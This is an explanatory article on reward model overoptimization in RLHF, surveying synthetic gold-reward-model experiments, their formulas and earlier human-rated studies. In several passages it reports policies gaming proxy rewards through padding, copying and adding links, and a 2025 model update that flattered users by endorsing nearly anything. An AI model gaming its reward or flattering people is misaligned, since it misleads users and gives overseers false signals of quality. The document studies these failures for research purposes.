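# Synthetic gold-reward-model experiments on reward overoptimization

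## Reward models, proxies and overoptimization

Developers can train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model whose score is a proxy for human judgment. Up to a point, higher scores go with better responses. Reward overoptimization occurs when the score keeps rising but the responses stop improving or get worse. Measuring this effect with people is expensive because they have to judge responses at every stage of the optimization. Researchers therefore often replace the people with a large, fixed "gold" reward model, and optimize a language model against a smaller reward model trained to imitate it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for these synthetic experiments.

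### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method for tasks where people can recognize a good result but cannot write down a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Using a learned reward saves labor because a reinforcement learner needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can judge directly. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

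The best-known version of the method for language models is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their version has three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. After pretraining, a language model only continues text, so the developers train it to imitate good answers. For InstructGPT, hired labelers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

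To build the reward model, the developers first had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The developers then took a language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on the pairs so that it would tend to give the higher-ranked response in each pair a higher number.

In the third step, the developers optimize the language model against the reward model. This step requires prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) but no further human labels, because the reward model scores the language model's outputs. The language model being optimized is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. The model before this step is called the *initial policy*.

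Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest edition November 2026) describes pipelines that have since gained many more stages. Some use rewards that a program can check, such as the correctness of a mathematical answer, and some merge the skills of several specialist models into one. Reward models trained on preferences are still used where no program can check the result, for instance in matters of style.

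### From comparisons to scores

A labeler's choice between two responses is not a number, and the reward model has to output one. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

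where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that labelers actually made become as probable as possible. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is

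$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the winner two points above the loser, but 2.13 if it scores the loser two points above the winner, in which case training makes a large correction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

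These formulas use only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability and no loss. Neither does adding a different constant for each prompt, because the labelers only compared responses to the same prompt. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 1. Researchers fix the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0, and Gao and colleagues shifted them so that the initial policy's responses averaged 0.

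Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices by splitting their labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted about 72% of the choices of labelers in the training groups and about 70% of those in the held-out group. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left little room for improvement on this measure. But a model can match people on average and still err in a consistent direction. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, which points to a bias toward longer summaries. Such an error does little harm when the model only ranks ordinary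 summaries, but it matters more when an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest.

### Two ways to optimize, and how far they go

The simplest optimizer is best-of-*n* sampling. The policy generates *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. Best-of-1 is the same as the initial policy, and optimization gets stronger as *n* increases. Each answer takes more computation because the policy has to generate *n* responses, but the method can still compete with more elaborate ones. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post from April 2022, reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a web browser, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning.

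Reinforcement learning does change the policy's weights. Experiments in this field usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete response. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score at each token (a word or piece of a word). PPO makes a token more likely if the result exceeds the estimate and less likely if it falls short. PPO also limits how much a single batch can change the policy. It divides each token's new probability by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Once that ratio has moved in the desired direction beyond a narrow band around 1, say from 0.8 to 1.2, the token stops contributing to the update. A later variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value function and compares each response's score with the scores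 of other responses to the same prompt.

Both methods shift the distribution of responses away from that of the initial policy, and researchers measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimized policy $\pi$ and an initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

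To compute the KL divergence, one draws responses from the optimized policy, takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under that policy than under the initial one, and averages the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of 0. Suppose someone samples from the initial policy until a response falls into a class that it produces 1% of the time, and keeps that response. The divergence is then $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6 nats. Many authors call the measure "KL distance", but it is not a true distance because swapping the two policies generally gives a different number.

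The same quantity can restrain the optimization. With a KL penalty, the reward for a response becomes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)},$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets how much movement costs. Take a response that scores 2 and whose logarithm in the second term is 10. With $\beta = 0.05$ it earns 1.5. Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

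According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy exploring, so that it does not collapse onto one kind of response, and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty differs from PPO's own limit on updates, which applies only to the step from one recent policy to the next, so many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, while many developers who train on checkable rewards had switched it off.

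### Goodhart's law

The reward model's score is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for a goal that is hard to measure. The general warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. He observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

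A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, and its score tracks quality reasonably well within that range. Strong optimization moves the policy toward responses that were rare or absent in the training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that the score on these responses comes to be dominated by superficial features that accompanied quality in that data.

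Suppose the initial policy writes answers of about 100 words, and the labelers compared answers of 50 to 150 words. In that range the longer answers were more complete, so the labelers preferred them, and the reward model learned to give one more point for every extra 100 words. True quality also rises with length at first, but readers eventually tire of padding. Both columns of scores start at 0 for the initial policy.

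| Average length of answer | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words (initial policy) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 150 words | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 200 words | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 300 words | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 400 words | 3.0 | −0.6 |

Between 100 and 200 words, optimization improves true quality, although the proxy already overstates the gain. Quality peaks a little above 200 words. At 300 words it is back to its level at 150, with a proxy score four times as high, and at 400 words the answers are worse than those of the initial policy. *Overoptimization* is the regime after the peak, where the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A gap between proxy score and true quality is not enough to count as overoptimization, since the gap is there from the first step. Length is a realistic feature to use in this example, since Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimized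 policies wrote very long answers even where a short one would have been preferable.

The example also separates overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. The reward model in the table, by contrast, picks the right answer from any new pair of answers between 50 and 150 words, so a test on held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem. Lambert describes overfitting as a failure to generalize on the right metric, and overoptimization as real improvement on a metric that was never quite right. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two less sharply, treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

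Something similar happened in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it endorse nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts the company's explanation in *Lecture 9* of a course based on the textbook. The training had included a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal had overpowered the main rewards. The offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trial comparisons preferred the new version. Some expert testers had said that it "felt off", but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery.

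### The four roles in a synthetic experiment

The true-quality values in the table above required no measurement. Measuring the true quality of a real policy means asking people to judge many responses at each stage, and small differences between stages require more judgments. A synthetic experiment uses a model's scores in place of these human judgments.

The *gold reward model* stands in for the human labelers. It is usually a large reward model already trained on human preferences. Its weights stay fixed, and within the experiment its scores count as true quality by definition. The *proxy reward model* corresponds to the reward model in ordinary RLHF. It learns from a limited set of comparisons, which come from the gold model instead of people. The *policy* is the language model that the researchers optimize against the proxy. The gold model is also the *final scorer*, which rates the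 optimized policy's outputs.

Before the language-model experiments, Christiano and colleagues had already replaced human labelers in some of their tests with a "synthetic oracle" that answered each comparison by looking up the true reward of the game or robot task. Nobody can look up the true reward of a helpful answer, so the stand-in for labelers in language experiments has to be a learned model.

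One pass through the experiment goes as follows.

1. The researchers collect prompts and have the initial policy write two responses to each.
2. The gold model scores both responses. In the simplest version, the one with the higher score counts as preferred. If the scores are 1.3 and 0.4, the record contains only the fact that the first response won.
3. The researchers train the proxy on these records, with the pairwise loss given earlier.
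4. They optimize the policy against the proxy, either by best-of-*n* sampling with larger and larger *n* or by PPO over many updates. The gold model takes no part in this step.
5. For each value of *n*, or at regular intervals during PPO, both reward models score a sample of the policy's responses. The two averages are the *proxy score* and the *gold score* at that stage.

Because neither model's scores have a natural zero, the researchers shift both so that the initial policy averages 0. They plot the two scores against the KL divergence from the initial policy. Overoptimization begins at the point where the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score is still rising.

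## Measuring with human raters and held-out reward models, 2019 to early 2022

Before gold reward models, researchers looked for overoptimization by asking people to judge policies optimized to different degrees, or by checking the policies with a second reward model trained on human data not used to train the first. Both methods showed the effect, but neither produced curves fine enough to compare reward models, mainly because human comparisons were so expensive.

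### Asking people

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. To compare two summarization policies, they had both summarize the same 1,024 texts, then asked three labelers to pick the better summary of each text and took the majority vote. The results were erratic. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 human labels beat one trained with 15,000 labels 79% of the time, but beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. With 1,024 texts, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points, so the choice of texts can't explain the 40% result. Training runs also differ by chance, but the researchers could not estimate by how much because repeating runs with human labelers was too expensive.

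The labelers preferred the 60,000-label policy's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, although the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. They concluded that the labelers had not evaluated the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

In the follow-up study, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers much more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. To measure overoptimization directly, they also trained a range of policies with PPO against one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the KL penalty to get different amounts of optimization. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written themselves. The researchers set the percentage of comparisons each policy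 won against the percentage the reward model predicted.

With light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries better than before. With more optimization, the true win rate fell below the predicted one, and eventually the labelers tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

The curve is based on only a few policies. The paper's appendix lists three that used this reward model, with penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, which ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the initial policy. The most heavily optimized policy on the curve reached 250 nats. The dataset gives a rough idea of how many human judgments were available for each policy, since the training data for the next reward model includes 981, 215 and 208 comparisons between those three policies' summaries and the Reddit users' own. With 208 comparisons, the 95% margin is about 7 percentage points either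 way. That is precise enough to show that quality rises and then falls, but the position of the peak remains very uncertain.

Coarse measurements are enough to distinguish proxies that differ a lot. Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-*n* sampling, with *n* up to 2,048, against three reward models and against ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower win rate, when they optimized against ROUGE than against any of the reward models. Two reward models that differ only in size or training data would be much harder to tell apart.

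### Checking with a second reward model

A cheaper approach is to score responses with a reward model trained on held-out data, which serves the same purpose as a held-out test set in ordinary machine learning. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) did this to study how performance changes with model size, the amount of data and the number of samples, because they found human evaluation too noisy and expensive. They trained a "validation" reward model with 175 billion parameters on a separate part of their comparisons. Its predictions matched people's choices well for best-of-*n* sampling, but the researchers did not claim it was reliable for policies optimized with reinforcement learning. The comparisons came mainly from policies trained by imitation and from best-of-*n* sampling, so both the validation model and the reward model it was used to check had seen few responses of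 the kind that reinforcement learning produces.

At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a systematic test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They regarded human comparison of snapshots from different stages of training as the rigorous method, but slow and expensive, so for most of their robustness work they split a dataset of about 140,000 human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then optimized policies against a "train" model from one half and scored the results with "test" models from the other.

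They did this for seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes then scored every policy without new human labels, giving 49 combinations of policy and test model size per set.

The two scores stayed close early in training and then separated, with the train model's score higher. In the paper's highlighted example, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues took the separation as a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the train model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

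To see what such a gap measures, split each model's score for a response into three parts: the true quality $q$, an error $s$ that both models make, and an error of the model's own, $e$. Then

$$r_{\text{train}} = q + s + e_{\text{train}}, \qquad r_{\text{test}} = q + s + e_{\text{test}},$$

and the gap between them is $e_{\text{train}} - e_{\text{test}}$. The optimizer looks for responses with a high $r_{\text{train}}$. It can find them by raising any of the three parts. If it raises $e_{\text{train}}$, the gap widens and the check works. If it raises $s$, both scores go up together and the gap doesn't change. Suppose the train score has gained 1.0 and the test score 0.7. The check has exposed 0.3 points of false progress, but some of the remaining 0.7 may be false as well.

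A check model can expose only errors that depend on how the comparisons were split between the two models, on mislabeled pairs, or on the random initialization of training. These errors matter more as the policy's responses become less like the training data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that reward models that agree on responses similar to their training data often disagree on responses unlike it. A growing gap between the two models' scores is therefore useful evidence of overoptimization.

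A check model can't reveal a preference that the labelers brought to both halves of the data. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for instance, often preferred responses that contained web links, even when the links did not work. A check model is also unreliable where both halves lack the same kind of example. In one test, the reward models scored a polished but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections well above an admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models misjudged this human-written answer because their training data contained only text from language models. They call their robustness experiments inconclusive because the train and test models may fail in the same places.

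The test score measures how much of the gain in the train model's score carries over to another model. Because the two models can share errors, the test score can keep rising after the point where people would start to find the responses worse. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of later policies, they found considerable improvement, but the amounts did not match the reward models' predictions.

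*Measuring Goodhart's law*, which OpenAI published in April 2022, treats the problem mathematically. The post assumes access to the true objective and leaves aside whether human preferences capture what people really want. Its worked example is best-of-*n* sampling with the largest WebGPT model, where the true objective was human labelers' preference and the validation reward model served as a substitute. An estimator that reuses the same samples for many values of *n* reduced the sampling needed. But the WebGPT experiments stopped at best-of-64, where labelers still preferred the selected answers to the initial policy's 68% of the time. For stronger optimization, the post gives only the rule of thumb that, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-*n* would need an *n* of around 60,000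 to get that far.

### What a precise curve would cost

Small differences already call for many human judgments, and Gao and colleagues point out that fitting a curve also takes many separate measurements. A rough calculation shows the scale. If people prefer a policy's responses about half the time, the number of comparisons needed for a 95% margin of 2 percentage points is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}400.$$

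Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 2 percentage points in win rate near 50% corresponds to a difference of only 0.08 in reward. Measuring ten points on a curve to that precision takes 24,000 comparisons, and measuring curves for eight proxies takes 192,000. That is about three times the size of the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released, and labeling their training set had already taken thousands of hours.

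Nakano and colleagues report that their labelers needed about 10 minutes per comparison because they had to check each claim in an answer against its references. The table applies that rate to eight curves of ten points each.

| 95% margin | Comparisons per point | Comparisons for eight curves | Labeler-hours at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 600 | 48,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 points | 2,400 | 192,000 | 32,000 |
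| 1 point | 9,600 | 768,000 | 128,000 |

The middle row amounts to 16 people working full-time for a year, or $640,000 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. Comparing short summaries is faster than checking references, so 32,000 hours is toward the high end for 192,000 comparisons. But the formula treats every comparison as independent, and in practice a few people make many of the comparisons. Five contractors supplied about half of the WebGPT data. If one of them has unusual tastes, more comparisons from that person won't average this out, and the real margin is wider than the calculated one.

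In a later experiment, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both a proxy and a gold model. Generating and scoring these 12.5 million answers took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs, a type of data-center chip, or roughly one hour per 18,000 answers. At that rate, generating and scoring the 384,000 responses in 192,000 pairs would take about 22 GPU-hours.

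The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, both far smaller than the largest WebGPT models, and their policy answered without browsing the web. The human labels that went into the gold model also cost money, although only once. Still, tens of GPU-hours is so much less than thousands of working hours that the difference would remain large even if the estimate were well off.

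### Other advantages of a fixed scorer

Even with an unlimited budget, human raters would not give consistent measurements over time. Bai and colleagues' group of crowdworkers changed during their project, and they thought its quality had probably improved. They also found smaller differences between models than in their earlier work. They attributed this mainly to a change in how they sampled responses, but said it might also be because the crowdworkers were different people or had come to expect more after weeks of using better models. Stiennon and colleagues checked for such drift by including the same kind of control comparison in most batches and tracking the result. It stayed roughly constant, but the checks used up labels.

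A reward model with fixed weights gives the same response the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. Researchers can therefore add a point to a curve months later, or rerun an experiment with one setting changed, without wondering whether the scoring has changed too. Other groups with the weights can do the same.

The scorer also gives a number for every response, whereas a human comparison records only which of two responses won. This matters most for best-of-*n* sampling. Researchers would normally pay people to judge only the responses that the proxy selected, but with a scorer they can rate all the candidates and then work out from the same set what the proxy would have selected at any smaller *n*. Having people judge the 12.5 million answers of Coste and colleagues in pairs would take about a million hours at WebGPT's 10 minutes a pair.

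Ziegler and colleagues had used a stand-in of this kind in 2019 for a different purpose. They trained a small classifier on Amazon reviews to judge whether a text was positive, and used it to simulate a labeler who always chose the most positive of several continuations of a story. Because the classifier gave them the true reward, they could measure how many simulated labels a reward model needed. With 20,000 to 60,000 labels, optimizing the learned reward model worked nearly as well as optimizing the classifier. But the classifier matched human judgment poorly. When people judged which continuations were positive and happy, they preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human labels 77% of the time over one optimized for the classifier.

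## The OpenAI experiment of October 2022

OpenAI had human-written demonstrations, a large collection of prompts and a reward model trained on human comparisons from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with that reward model and measured overoptimization for proxies of many sizes. OpenAI published the paper on October 19, 2022, and a revised version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023. The main results are two short formulas that give the gold score as a function of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

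### Models and data

The policies were GPT-3-series models, with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and 6 billion in a comparison of policy sizes. The researchers produced the initial policies by fine-tuning these models on the InstructGPT demonstrations for two passes through the data.

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of the human comparisons in their data were between responses from supervised models, with some from models trained by PPO. They classified about 46% of the customers' prompts as requests for a piece of writing, 12% as open questions and 11% as requests for ideas.

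The proxies had the same architecture as the gold model but were smaller, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller still, but left them out because they did barely better than chance and did not follow the trend. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, always choosing the one with the higher score, and the researchers kept 10% for validation.

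The researchers then optimized against each proxy using best-of-*n* sampling or PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero in all PPO runs except when studying the penalty itself, and mostly kept PPO's default settings. They warn that other settings might produce different trends.

The paper follows one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", through best-of-*n* sampling with the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 12-million-parameter proxy.

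| *n* | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 10 candidates, the proxy gives its highest score to the right answer, but with 30 it gives it to a wrong one. The gold score rises and falls irregularly because this is a single prompt. Averaged over many prompts, it follows a smooth curve. The gold model also rates the pothole slightly above the sponge. The experiment defines quality as the gold score, so this doesn't count as a mistake, though most people would call it one.

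### Putting the scores on one scale

Because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. Suppose optimization raises the average score from 2.3 to 3.1 under one proxy and from −0.4 to 0.6 under another. The second proxy's score rose more, by 1.0 against 0.8, even though it ended lower. After recentring, the height of each curve is the gain from optimization.

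The unit of the reward scores is also arbitrary. The researchers rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation. They later decided this step was unnecessary, but kept it. They also rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's degree of confidence, which the all-or-nothing training labels did not include. Without that correction, the gap between a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of 1 would partly reflect a difference in units.

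The researchers made all these adjustments to the scores after the experiments. Shifting or rescaling the scores does not change which response best-of-*n* sampling picks. The scale of the reward could in principle affect PPO, but the researchers thought this unlikely to matter because their optimizer, Adam, largely cancels out the scale of the loss.

### The two curves

The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$. A policy 4 nats from the initial one has $d = 2$, and one 9 nats away has $d = 3$.

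Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a reason why scores should rise with the square root. Suppose the true scores of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a new policy is at most $K$ nats away, a standard inequality limits its gain in average score, $\Delta$. For every positive number $t$,

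$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the value that makes the limit tightest, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-*n* sampling with a perfect reward model comes close to this limit. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000, which gives a limit of 3.44 standard deviations.

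With an imperfect proxy, the gold score rises more slowly and eventually turns down. Gao and colleagues found that two different formulas fit the gold score, one for each method of optimization:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ mainly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it later declines. Their values depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. The paper plots the fitted values without listing them, so the numbers in the following calculation are invented.

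For best-of-*n* with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0.8 - 0.4d$, which reaches zero at $d = 2$. The peak is at 4 nats, or an *n* of about 147, and the gold score there is $2 \times (0.8 - 0.4) = 0.8$. The score falls only to 0.76 at *n* = 1,000, but to 0.53 at *n* = 60,000. It would return to 0, the level of the initial policy, at $d = 4$, which is 16 nats and would take about 24 million responses per prompt.

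For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the slope of the gold score is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which reaches zero when $\log d = 1$. The gold score therefore peaks at 0.82, where $d = e \approx 2.72$ and the KL divergence is $d^2 \approx 7.4$ nats. The same steps with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ left as symbols give the general results.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
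|---|---|---|
| Value of $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Value of $d$ where the gold score is back at 0 | $\alpha / \beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-*n*, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.)

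The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola in $d$, so the score falls as steeply as it rose, while the reinforcement learning curve falls more gently. In the experiments, PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to raise or lower the gold score, so equal values of $d$ don't mean equal amounts of optimization.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying various forms on their data, not by deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near $d = 0$, because its slope approaches infinity there. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ removes this problem, but the resulting curve predicted later scores much worse. Using a power of $d$ instead also works, but it adds a third coefficient, and the best fits had such small exponents that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

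The researchers had less success with the proxy score and found no formula they were satisfied with. The score looks almost linear in $d$, but straight lines fitted to the early part of the data gave poor predictions.

### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-*n* formula on data they had not used to choose it. They settled on the formula when they had results only up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats, compared the scores with curves fitted only to the earlier range, and judged the predictions accurate.

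This is better evidence than a good fit, although a 60-fold increase in *n* raises $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%. The test also covers only one of the two formulas. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and checked them against the rest, but they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) provided some outside support for the reinforcement learning formula. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score, the same formula described how often the policy's answers beat the reference answers, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Since the formula also works with a different training method and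 judge, it is probably not specific to OpenAI's reward models.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for all sizes, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, a small change in it has a large effect. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 7.4 to 16.4 nats and raises it from 0.82 to 1.01.

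More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A proxy that guesses at random has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Gao and colleagues report a loss of 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. The last two runs had the same number of training steps, so the improvement came from having more distinct examples. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass the threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the researchers thought it might be an artifact of their setup. They also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

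The policy's size mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, though one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The result held with both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion one, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

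Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of the amount of data as neatly as the effect of proxy size. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with *n* up to 8,192. This peak grew very slowly, in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

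Their explanation again treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and in their simplified model the labels carry no information about any others. Optimization can therefore do no better than choose the best of those $2M$, and the expected maximum of $2M$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. Together with the earlier limit, this means that moving the policy further than about $\log M$ nats brings no more benefit. The threshold is even lower if only some of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt.

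The evidence against faster growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and plain $\log M$ for 99.0%, against 57% for growth in proportion to $M$. Statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ only for the two larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so adding more comparisons for the same prompts might have a different effect.

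### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues interpreted their two coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can go wrong.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus random error, the responses with the highest proxy scores tend to be good responses that also had lucky errors. Write $X$ for the gold score and $Z$ for the error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and independent of each other. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is then

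$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the gold score, the fraction is 0.8. A response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.6, and one with a proxy score of 4 has 3.2. The proxy overestimates the gold score in both cases, but a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, so noise of this kind can't produce a peak.

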